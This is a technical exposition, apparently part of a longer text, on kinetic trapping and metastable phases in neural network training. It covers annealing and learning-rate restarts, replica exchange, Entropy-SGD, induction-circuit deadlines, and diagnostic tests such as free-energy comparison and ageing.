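A classical theorem guarantees that annealing succeeds if the temperature falls slowly enough, following T = c / log t at step t, with c at least the height of the barrier around the deepest trap. Under this schedule, the probability of crossing a barrier of height d at step t is roughly exp(−d/T) = t^(−d/c). If c is at least d, the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, so the process always gets another chance to escape. If c is smaller, the sum is finite and the process may stay trapped permanently.

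The guarantee has little practical value. With a barrier of 0.01 and c = 0.01, the temperature reaches 0.0005 only after e²⁰ steps, or about 5 × 10⁸. Escape times at a temperature of 0.0005 have the same exponential factor. The guarantee is also for reaching the lowest loss, not the most posterior mass, so cooling should stop at T = 1/n if the goal is to find the Bayes-favoured phase.

Faster cooling can still save time if there is a temperature at which the system can already cross the barrier and also prefers the right phase. In the earlier example of phases A and B, with 2,000 examples and a barrier of 0.01 on the way from A to B, the thermal picture gives:

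| Temperature | Share of time in B at equilibrium | Exponential factor in the wait to leave A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 33% | 22,000 |
| 0.0008 | 97% | 270,000 |
| 0.0005 | almost 100% | 5 × 10⁸ |

A run could stay at a temperature of 0.0008 until it had probably crossed the barrier, then cool to 0.0005. The wait would be about 1,800 times shorter than if the run stayed at 0.0005 throughout. Above about 0.00096, however, A is favoured, and a run that cooled quickly from there would often freeze in the wrong phase. If the barrier is still too high to cross at 0.00096, annealing has no useful temperature.

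### Restarting the learning rate

Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, repeatedly lower the learning rate along half a cosine wave and then return it to its starting value, without resetting the weights:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π · epochs since the restart / length of the cycle))

In one of their schedules the first cycle lasts 10 epochs and each later one is twice as long, so restarts fall at epochs 10, 30, 70 and 150. With η_max = 0.05 and η_min = 0, the third cycle runs as follows:

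| Epoch | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 30 (restart) | 0.0500 |
| 40 | 0.0427 |
| 50 | 0.0250 |
| 60 | 0.0073 |
| 69 | 0.0001 |
| 70 (restart) | 0.0500 |

If SGD noise acts as heat, each restart warms the network and the rest of the cycle anneals it. A high learning rate can also make the weights overshoot and leave a sharply curved valley, and it speeds up any slow descent.

On CIFAR-10, this schedule gave a wide residual network a test error of 4.03%, against 4.13% for an ordinary schedule that lowers the learning rate in steps. The best result, 3.86%, came from a single decay over all 200 epochs with no restart. On CIFAR-100, the schedule with restarts did better than the single decay (19.58% against 19.98%). The schedules with doubling cycles also reached good accuracy two to four times sooner than the ordinary one. These gains are useful, but they don't show that a restart takes the network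 into a new phase.

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) looked for such evidence in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with the same cycle lengths and saved the weights just before the restarts. Along the straight line between the weights from epochs 70 and 150, the training loss rose well above its value at either end. Ordinary SGD showed no such rise between its own stages. But a bent path of low loss joined the two sets of weights saved before restarts, and neither set seemed to be at a local minimum or in a separate basin. They concluded that the usual explanation, that restarts help SGD escape local minima, may be too simple.

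A high loss along a straight line therefore does not prove that there is an energy barrier, because a barrier must block every path. Huang and Deng describe a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently deep and wide networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, the weights with loss below any given level form one connected set. In such a network, some path always leads from a poor solution to a better one without the loss rising, at least when the loss has no weight penalty. If a restart helps there, it must do so other than by overcoming an energy barrier, for example by speeding up movement along a winding valley.

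*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the learning rate can trigger generalisation at a chosen time. A small transformer memorised 20% of the addition pairs modulo 117 at a low learning rate. Raising the rate to 0.01 made it generalise, even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

The same method closed the warm-start gap on CIFAR-10, provided the researchers also stopped the weights from growing. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling the weights may leave the outputs unchanged, so a step of the same length has half the effect. Neither result shows that the networks crossed a barrier, because they may only have been descending slowly. A descent that took 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would take about a million at 0.001, which was the length of the whole run.

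### Cyclical sampling and replica exchange

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use the same cosine cycle to sample from a posterior. In the first part of each cycle, the steps are large and the algorithm adds no noise. In the second part, the steps are small and it samples with

w ← w − α∇U(w) + √(2α) · ε

where α is the step size and U is n times the average loss minus the log prior, estimated from a batch. The large steps are meant to carry the sampler out of one region, and the noisy small steps then explore the next.

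The first test of the cyclical sampler used a two-dimensional landscape with 25 equal peaks and four chains of 50,000 steps. The cyclical sampler found all 25 peaks, while an ordinary sampler with shrinking step sizes found four.

On CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of the cyclical samples gave a test error of 4.29%, against 5.20% for the ordinary sampler. The individual cyclical samples were less accurate than the ordinary ones, so the gain came from averaging networks that make different mistakes. Test error rose sharply on the straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles, but not between samples from the ordinary run. These results are good evidence that the cyclical samples are varied, but weaker evidence that they come from different phases, for the reason Gotmare and colleagues give.

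The samples also don't show how much posterior mass each region has. If one phase has 1,000 times the mass of another but the noiseless stage leads to each equally often, half the samples will come from each phase unless the researchers reweight them. The toy landscape could not reveal this problem because its peaks all had equal mass. The convergence proof leaves out the noiseless stage.

Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, avoids this bias. It runs several copies of the network at different temperatures and now and then offers to swap the weights of two neighbours. For a cold copy with loss L₁ at temperature T₁ and a hot one with loss L₂ at T₂, it accepts the swap with probability

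min(1, exp((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(L₁ − L₂)))

The hot copies cross energy barriers, and swaps move the states they reach to the cold copies. The acceptance rule keeps each copy's long-run distribution correct for its own temperature.

Suppose a cold copy at temperature 0.0005 is in phase A and a hot copy at 0.0008 has reached B. Thermal motion adds about the LLC times the temperature to the average loss, so the average loss is 0.101 for the cold copy and 0.084 for the hot one. The method always accepts a swap between them, which moves the cold copy to B. The reverse swap, which would move the cold copy from B back to A, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

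The main difficulty is the number of copies needed. Swaps become rare unless neighbouring temperatures differ by a fraction of at most about 1/√LLC. For an LLC of 50,000, covering a twofold range of temperature takes roughly 150 copies. Chains that run in parallel without swapping are easier to arrange, but a trapped chain cannot use the others to escape.

### Optimisers that look for dense regions

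Entropy-SGD changes the objective instead of the temperature. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, took the idea of local entropy from the work on binary perceptrons and adapted it to continuous weights. The method maximises

F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

which is large when there are many low-loss weights w′ near w. A small γ takes in a wide neighbourhood, and a large γ a narrow one. The slope of −F at w is γ times the difference between w and the average position of w′, so the method only has to estimate that average. Each update has two stages:

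1. Start w′ at w and take 5 to 20 noisy steps, w′ ← w′ − η′(∇L(w′) − γ(w − w′)) + noise, keeping a running average μ.
2. Move the weights towards that average: w ← w − ηγ(w − μ).

This helps when a wide region is hard to detect from any single point in it. The changed objective can also smooth out small bumps in the loss.

In practice, the inner loop samples much less widely than the formula implies. The formula corresponds to a temperature of 1, but the noise that Chaudhari and colleagues added in their CIFAR-10 experiment corresponds to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Apart from mini-batch noise, the inner loop is therefore close to plain descent, and the method is close to averaging the weights over a short stretch of training.

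Entropy-SGD's results were mostly similar to those of standard optimisers. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.81%, against 7.71% for SGD. A recurrent language model reached a perplexity of 77.7 after the equivalent of 25 passes through the data, against 78.6 after 55 passes with SGD (lower is better). Training loss was always lower with Entropy-SGD, and Chaudhari and colleagues infer that wide valleys lie deeper than the places where SGD presumably gets stuck. But Entropy-SGD could also have reached a lower loss by getting closer to the bottom of the same valley, and they did not compare the two sets of solutions in a way that would distinguish these explanations.

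Replicated SGD reaches a similar objective with several networks that train together:

wₐ ← wₐ − η∇L(wₐ) − ηγ(wₐ − w̄)

where w̄ is the average of all the copies. The last term pulls the copies together, so they can all have low loss only where good solutions are close to one another. With y copies around a shared centre, the combined weight of that centre is exp(F) to the power y, the same kind of reweighting that brought the rare dense clusters of the binary perceptron to light. Chaudhari and colleagues credit a related method, elastic averaging SGD, with better generalisation because its copies settle in the same wide valley. They designed Entropy-SGD to avoid the cost of running and coordinating the copies.

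A new objective can favour a different phase from the posterior. Take two valleys in one dimension, a sharp one with a minimum loss of 0 and a curvature of 10,000, and a wide one with a minimum loss of 1 and a curvature of 1. At γ = 1, F is about 3.3 higher at the centre of the wide valley than at the centre of the sharp one, but with 100 examples the posterior favours the sharp valley by about 95 nats. An optimiser that maximises F by finding the wide valley therefore moves away from the phase the posterior favours.

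### Swapping weights to shorten grokking

Physicists speed up simulations of glass by swapping particles of different sizes, which ordinary motion would almost never do. Chan and colleagues tried the equivalent on the one-layer transformer that learns x² + y modulo 67. Their method tracks the path of the weights over 20 epochs. When a layer's path becomes nearly straight, the method swaps the values of random pairs of weights within that layer, changing up to about 2% of the weights.

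The method undoes the swaps only if the training loss rises above its value at the start of training. That value is about 4.2 for a network that guesses among 67 answers, so the method can keep swaps that erase almost everything the network has memorised. Simulated annealing at the posterior's temperature would essentially never accept such a rise in loss, so the method can aid a search but does not sample from the posterior.

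Networks with swapping generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Swapping leaves the overall size of a layer's weights unchanged, so it did not help by shrinking them. Adding large Gaussian noise to the weights gave a similar speed-up, which suggests that swapping itself is not essential.

Chan and colleagues interpret this as release from a glass-like arrest. A simpler explanation may be that the swaps restore the gradients by disrupting the memorised fit, much as shrinking the weights does after a warm start. They could test this by shrinking the weights, without any random change, until the loss rises by the same amount. If that shortened the delay as much as the swaps do, random exploration would not be needed to explain the result. So far the evidence comes from one task and one small architecture.

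### Circuits that form only before a deadline

Language models may become unable to learn some abilities if they train on other data for too long. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. The study has a single author and covers models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on plain text for a set time and then added passages with repeated tokens. When the passages were included from the start, induction appeared after 506 steps. When the model first trained on plain text for 600 or 1,200 steps, induction appeared about 1,100 steps after the passages were added. After 3,600 steps of plain text, it did not appear in 4,400 further steps. Dong puts the deadline for adding the passages at about 3,200 steps for this model and beyond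 8,000 for a model with 410 million parameters. The validation loss fell smoothly throughout, with no sign of the deadline.

Induction depends on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head's query and key weights determine where it looks, and its value and output weights determine what it passes on. Dong took six models past the deadline and gave new random values to different parts of copies of each:

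| Weights reset | Models that learned induction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Queries and keys | 6 of 6 |
| Values and outputs | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

This is strong evidence that, in this small model, the damage is in where the heads attend. Their attention had become more concentrated during the wait, which left fewer heads available for a new task.

Models past the deadline could still recover without a reset when repeated passages made up more than about 70% of the mix. The experiment also does not establish kinetic trapping in the Bayesian sense, because Dong did not estimate which phase the posterior favours. The data changed partway through, so the favoured phase depends on whether the plain text from the waiting period is included in the data.

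Dong also tested annealing, adding Gaussian noise of size √(2ηT) to every weight at each step because none of the ordinary sources of randomness in training behaved like a temperature. In small transformers, the noise did not make two-part circuits form faster, but three-part circuits formed 23–41% sooner at the best temperature, about 0.003. This fits the idea that noise helps only when there is a barrier to cross.

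However, the count of three parts is uncertain. On a task of adding K earlier tokens, Dong found that networks learned the true sum for K = 2 but a two-part algebraic shortcut for K ≥ 3. If the annealing runs used that task, the heat may have helped the shortcut form.

### Limits of heat and schedules

Noise can destroy a circuit that has already formed. In Dong's experiments with the same family of language models, noise at a temperature of 0.001 destroyed induction but left one of the heads it depends on intact. Turning the noise off did not always reverse the damage, and after a period at high temperature, none of 16 runs on real text recovered through cooling alone. The noise had increased the weights by a factor of 5 to 24 and made attention extremely concentrated. When Dong combined cooling with scaling the attention weights back to a normal size, all six runs recovered.

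Raising the temperature may not help training cross an entropic barrier. In the valley model of Di Carlo and colleagues, a higher temperature only speeds up movement, and in the regression problems of Bandeira and colleagues, more noise would make matters worse. Raising the learning rate also doesn't help a unit that receives no gradient, although shrink-and-perturb or added weight noise can revive it.

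A better schedule can remove a trap that is specific to one algorithm, as when Sarao Mannelli and colleagues introduced the tensor data gradually. But if no efficient algorithm can solve a problem, as researchers conjecture for sparse parity with noisy labels, then no schedule can make training efficient, because training with that schedule would itself be an efficient algorithm.

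## How to tell whether a trained network is in a metastable phase

A network that has stopped improving may be trapped, or it may already be in the best phase its data support. To show that it is trapped, a researcher has to establish three things:

1. Another phase exists.
2. For the same data and prior, that phase has a lower local free energy.
3. The network fails to reach it in the time allowed.

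Most tests are relevant to only one of these claims. The training set also has to stay fixed, because changing it changes the posterior. Bi and colleagues chose one split of the pairs for each setting and reused it for all 50 seeds, so the differences between their runs came from training alone. They also named results that would have refuted their claim, such as crossing points that drifted as p grew.

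### Finding the other phase

A training run doesn't show phases it never enters, so the alternative phase has to be identified from a calculation (as with the polygons), a known solution such as a teacher's weights, or another run that reached a lower loss.

Estimating the LLC at the trained solution doesn't help. The estimator starts a sampler at the solution, keeps it nearby and measures how far the average loss rises:

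estimated λ = n · (average loss nearby − loss at the solution) / log n

The estimated local learning coefficient λ depends only on the loss near the trained weights. In the worked example with phases A and B, A has the same λ before and after the posterior switches to B. A negative estimate suggests that there is lower loss nearby, but a phase further away does not affect the estimate.

### Comparing free energies

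The quickest way to compare two phases is to estimate the free energy of each as F ≈ nL + λ log n, but the errors can be large. At a million examples, an error of 5 in the difference between the two LLCs shifts the free energy difference by 69 nats, and an error of 0.0001 in the difference between the two losses shifts it by 100. The formula also leaves out the constants, so a difference of a few nats is weak evidence that the posterior favours one phase.

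Thermodynamic integration includes the constants. Let the data count with a weight s, which rises from 0 to 1. The free energy of a phase then changes at a rate equal to the average of nLₙ over samples drawn from that phase at weight s, so

F = −log(prior mass of the phase) + ∫₀¹ (average of nLₙ at weight s) ds

In a phase with LLC λ, the average is about nL + λ/s once s is well above 1/n. Integrating λ/s from 1/n to 1 gives λ log n, as in the formula. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar identity in reverse, to get the expected loss from the slope of a calculated free energy.

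The integration is difficult at small s because the data hardly hold the sampler in the phase, so the researcher has to draw a boundary and reject moves that cross it. The researcher can't leave out the small values, because each factor of ten in s adds the same 2.3λ nats. It helps to run the integration with s rising and then falling, since the two results will disagree if the sampler was too slow to reach equilibrium.

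Sampling the whole posterior avoids these calculations if the chains mix. A common check compares chains that start in different places. If V is the variance between the chains' average losses and W is the variance within a chain, then

R̂ ≈ √(1 + V/W)

should be close to 1. Suppose three chains sit in a phase with a loss of 0.10 and three in a phase with a loss of 0.08, and the loss within each chain has a standard deviation of 0.002. R̂ is then about 5.6, a clear failure. But if all six chains sit in the same phase, R̂ is close to 1 even if that phase has almost no posterior mass.

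R̂ can also fail for a harmless reason. Reordering the six features of the superposition network gives 720 versions of the same solution, so chains can have different weights even when they have found the same solution. Chen and colleagues compared polygons rather than weights. They required each chain to visit every phase that any other chain had visited, and treated a chain that stayed in a narrow band of loss as a warning sign.

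### Testing the training run

One test is to start training runs from both phases. If runs that start in the alternative phase stay there while runs from the original phase soon leave it, the original phase was at most a weak trap. If both groups stay, both phases are long-lived, but the result doesn't show which one the posterior favours. Barbier and colleagues started samplers at the teacher's weights and needed a free-energy calculation to determine which phase was favoured. A network can also stay where it starts because it receives no gradient.

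To look for hysteresis, a researcher raises a setting such as weight decay and then lowers it again. But any slow system lags behind a changing setting, so the sweep has to be repeated at several speeds. A simple lag shrinks roughly in proportion to the speed. If an energy barrier is holding the network back, sweeping ten times more slowly lets it cross a barrier only 2.3 times the temperature higher. In the deep linear network, the barrier to unlearning falls from 0.022 to 0.009 as weight decay rises from 0.295 to 0.320. At a temperature of 0.001, a tenfold slower sweep would change the weight decay at which the network switches by only about 0.004.

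If N runs each spend t steps in a phase and none leaves, the mean wait before leaving is probably longer than Nt/3 (with 95% confidence, if waits are exponentially distributed). Copying a network and training the copies with more noise can shorten the wait. Extra noise also raises the loss and can change which phase is preferred, so each copy should return to the original settings before being compared with the original network. A copy that ends in a third phase gives no evidence about the transition from the first phase to the second.

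One test is to measure how escape time changes with noise. If a network is trapped behind an energy barrier, the logarithm of the escape time should grow in proportion to one over the noise strength. As with the linear networks, a straight line over a few learning rates is weak evidence. The test also depends on what counts as an escape. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained image classifiers with thermal noise and found that the time for the weights to move was inversely proportional to temperature. In networks with weight decay or too few weights to fit the data, this time stopped depending on temperature when the noise was low. Neither pattern looks like escape over a barrier. But in the networks with weight decay, they measured how long it took a tenth of the weights to move by 1/300 of the weights' overall spread, and a network can move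 that far without leaving its phase.

A researcher can join two solutions by a chain of intermediate networks and adjust the chain to reduce the highest loss along it. This gives an upper limit on the energy barrier, because a better path may exist. A path along which the loss never rises rules out an energy barrier but not an entropic one. In the valley model of Di Carlo and colleagues, for example, only the narrowing of the valley holds the network back. The researcher therefore has to measure the curvature across the path as well as the loss along it.

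### Ageing

Physicists recognise glasses partly by ageing, which means that a material changes more slowly the longer it has existed. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for ageing in neural networks by measuring how far the weights move in t steps after a waiting time t_w:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = average over all weights of (w at t_w − w at t_w + t)²

In a system that has settled down, this depends only on t. In an ageing system, it also depends on t_w.

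They trained four kinds of network, from a single hidden layer to an 18-layer residual network, and found ageing while the loss was falling. In most of them the ageing stopped once the training loss was near zero. After correction for the changing strength of the SGD noise, the curves for different waiting times then matched. (They could not train the residual network for long enough to see this clearly.)

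The single-layer network also aged, even though it closely resembled one for which other researchers had proved that no bad local minima exist. Baity-Jesi and colleagues therefore attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. A standard model of a glass also ages without crossing barriers on the timescales that simulations can reach. Ageing therefore shows that a network hasn't settled, but doesn't establish that a barrier is trapping it.

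When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, the loss levelled off above zero and the weights' movement looked much more like that of a glass. Kerr Winter and Janssen later found a similar divide. Their networks aged at low temperature if they had weight decay or too few weights to fit the data, but never if they had enough weights and no weight decay. Baity-Jesi and colleagues did see ageing in large networks, but the results are compatible because Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after an initial period of training, when their large networks were already at almost zero loss. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) notes that the theory of when networks age is still incomplete.

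The absence of ageing doesn't rule out trapping either. If a network settles within its phase in 1,000 steps but needs a billion to escape, it will look stationary in any run of ordinary length.

### Copy heads and the order of two limits

Lavie and colleagues calculated which attention pattern the posterior favours in a one-layer network that must copy the previous token at every position. Their sequences had 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the favoured pattern switches abruptly at about 300 training sequences, from equal attention on every position to attention on the previous one. With linear attention, a simplified version, the copying pattern develops gradually as the number of sequences grows. Networks trained with Adam matched both predictions closely.

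For linear attention, however, the match covers only some of the runs. Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each data size, and the linear-attention runs split into two groups with different losses. They excluded the higher-loss group from the comparison because the theory describes the global minimum, which all the softmax runs reached. They disclose this and selected runs by loss, not by attention pattern, so the agreement on the patterns is still informative. But a study of trapping would need to measure the share of runs they excluded.

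They justify the selection by noting that the order of two limits may matter. The theory takes training time to infinity first and then noise to zero, so the network always has time to find the best minimum. Training without noise reverses the order, and a network in a poor minimum stays there however long it runs. By the thermal law, if the factor C is about one step, a run of a million steps can cross a barrier of 0.01 only when T is above about 0.0007. Below that value, reducing the noise brings the theory closer to its zero-noise limit but makes the run less likely to match the theory's prediction.

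They also compared the theory with a Langevin sampler started from the minimum that Adam had found. The starting point doesn't matter if the run is long enough, but it's unclear whether this run was. Starting the sampler from the excluded linear-attention networks would test this directly.

The type of transition is also an unreliable sign of trapping. Softmax attention has two competing minima and a sudden jump between them, yet no run got stuck. The runs that got stuck used linear attention, where the copying pattern emerges smoothly.

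### Diagnosing the pentagon

The superposition network has only 18 weights, so every one of these tests is affordable. The table covers the case with 1,000 examples.

| Test | Done? | Would indicate trapping | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD from both polygons | No runs from the hexagon | Both polygons persist | Pentagons soon become hexagons |
| Weight decay up, then down | No | A gap between the two switches that survives slow sweeps | A gap that shrinks in proportion to speed |
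| Longer runs and noisier branches | Up to 225,000 steps, few pentagons | Widely varying waits, shorter with noise | Similar waits in every branch |
| Escape time against noise | No | Log of the wait grows with 1/noise | Wait hardly depends on noise |
| Best connecting path | One route, calculated below | Every route climbs or narrows | A route that does neither |
| Loss and LLC | Yes | Hexagon has lower free energy | Pentagon has lower free energy |
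| Thermodynamic integration | No | Hexagon has lower free energy | Pentagon has lower free energy |
| Ageing | No | Nothing decisive | Nothing decisive |
| Several Monte Carlo chains | Yes, mixed at n = 1,000 | Most samples are hexagons | Most samples are pentagons |

The mixed chains support the first two claims at n = 1,000, although the free-energy formula is inconclusive there. The evidence for the third claim, that training fails to reach the hexagon, is weak. Even if four runs had stayed pentagons for all 225,000 steps, that would show only that the mean wait for a hexagon is longer than about 300,000 steps.

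The useful range of weight decay for the sweep is easy to estimate. Weight decay pulls the pentagon's unused bias towards zero, where the pentagon can turn into a 5⁺-gon. The hexagon's loss is 0.0136 lower than the 5⁺-gon's, but half its squared weight norm is 2.75 higher. If their shapes don't change much, the 5⁺-gon should therefore have the lower regularised loss when weight decay is above about 0.005.

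The loss formula of Chen and colleagues also makes it possible to put a ceiling on the energy barrier. Start from the pentagon and raise the unused bias to zero, which costs nothing. Then let the sixth arrow grow in the middle of the gap between two corners, move those corners apart, and adjust the other lengths and biases along the way. A rough optimisation by hand gives:

| Length of the sixth arrow | Loss |
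|---|---|
| 0 (pentagon) | 0.0687 |
| 0.4 | 0.0685 |
| 0.5 | 0.0698 |
| 0.6 | 0.0705 |
| 0.7 | 0.0698 |
| 1.0 | 0.0588 |
| 1.32 (hexagon) | 0.0482 |

The barrier from the pentagon is therefore at most about 0.0018, less than a tenth of the drop in loss that follows. The barrier from the 5⁺-gon, whose loss is 0.0618, is at most about 0.0087. These are upper bounds because another route might have a lower barrier.

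These ceilings fit the sampling results. Under Chen and colleagues' definition of the likelihood, a barrier of 0.0087 multiplies the time a chain takes to leave the 5⁺-gon by about 80 at n = 1,000, where the chains mixed, and by about 40 million at n = 4,000, where most of them got stuck.

SGD ran at a much lower temperature than the sampler. If single-example gradients vary by σ in each weight, SGD noise corresponds to a temperature of about ησ²/2b, where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. Even with σ = 1, a high estimate for losses this small, the temperature is only 0.000125. At that temperature, a barrier of 0.0018 makes escape take nearly two million times longer. So if the real barrier is close to the ceiling, SGD could easily be stuck at a pentagon that the sampler leaves easily. However, the thermal law is only a rough guide to SGD, and the unused feature's missing gradient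 could also keep SGD there.

Two experiments would do much to settle the question. A thousand runs from small random weights would show how often ordinary training ends in a pentagon. Training could then continue from those pentagons with Gaussian noise added to the weights at a temperature of 0.001, where even the barrier from the 5⁺-gon multiplies the wait to escape by only about 6,000. If the pentagons turned into hexagons and stayed that way after the noise stopped, while copies trained without added noise remained pentagons, that would be strong evidence of trapping.

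### What is affordable for a large language model

Many of these tests take a lot of compute even for small networks. Kerr Winter and Janssen trained about 10,000 networks, many of them for more than 100 CPU-hours each, and the largest had 34,522 weights. Lavie and colleagues used about 100 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU to study a single attention head. For a large language model, nobody has enough compute for full training runs at many noise levels, slow sweeps in both directions, thermodynamic integration or well-mixed Monte Carlo chains.

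Measuring the loss along a given path at twenty points, with a million tokens each, takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train on a trillion tokens, although finding a good curved path takes some extra training. Branching from a saved checkpoint is also feasible, since ten branches that each last 2% of the original run add 20% to its compute. LLC estimates are feasible on a sample of the data but, as in small networks, cannot detect distant phases.

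To look for another phase, developers could train a second copy of the model on the same tokens in a different order. If the two copies end with different losses, the gap alone may show which one the posterior favours. The LLC can't exceed half the number of weights, so for a model with a billion weights and a trillion training tokens, the complexity terms of the two copies can differ by at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ nats. A loss gap of 0.014 nats per token would outweigh this difference, counting each token as an example and ignoring constants. If the gap is smaller, developers need LLC estimates for both copies to tell which one the posterior favours. They could then continue training the copy it favours less in several branches, some with extra noise, to test whether it can reach the other phase within the remaining budget.
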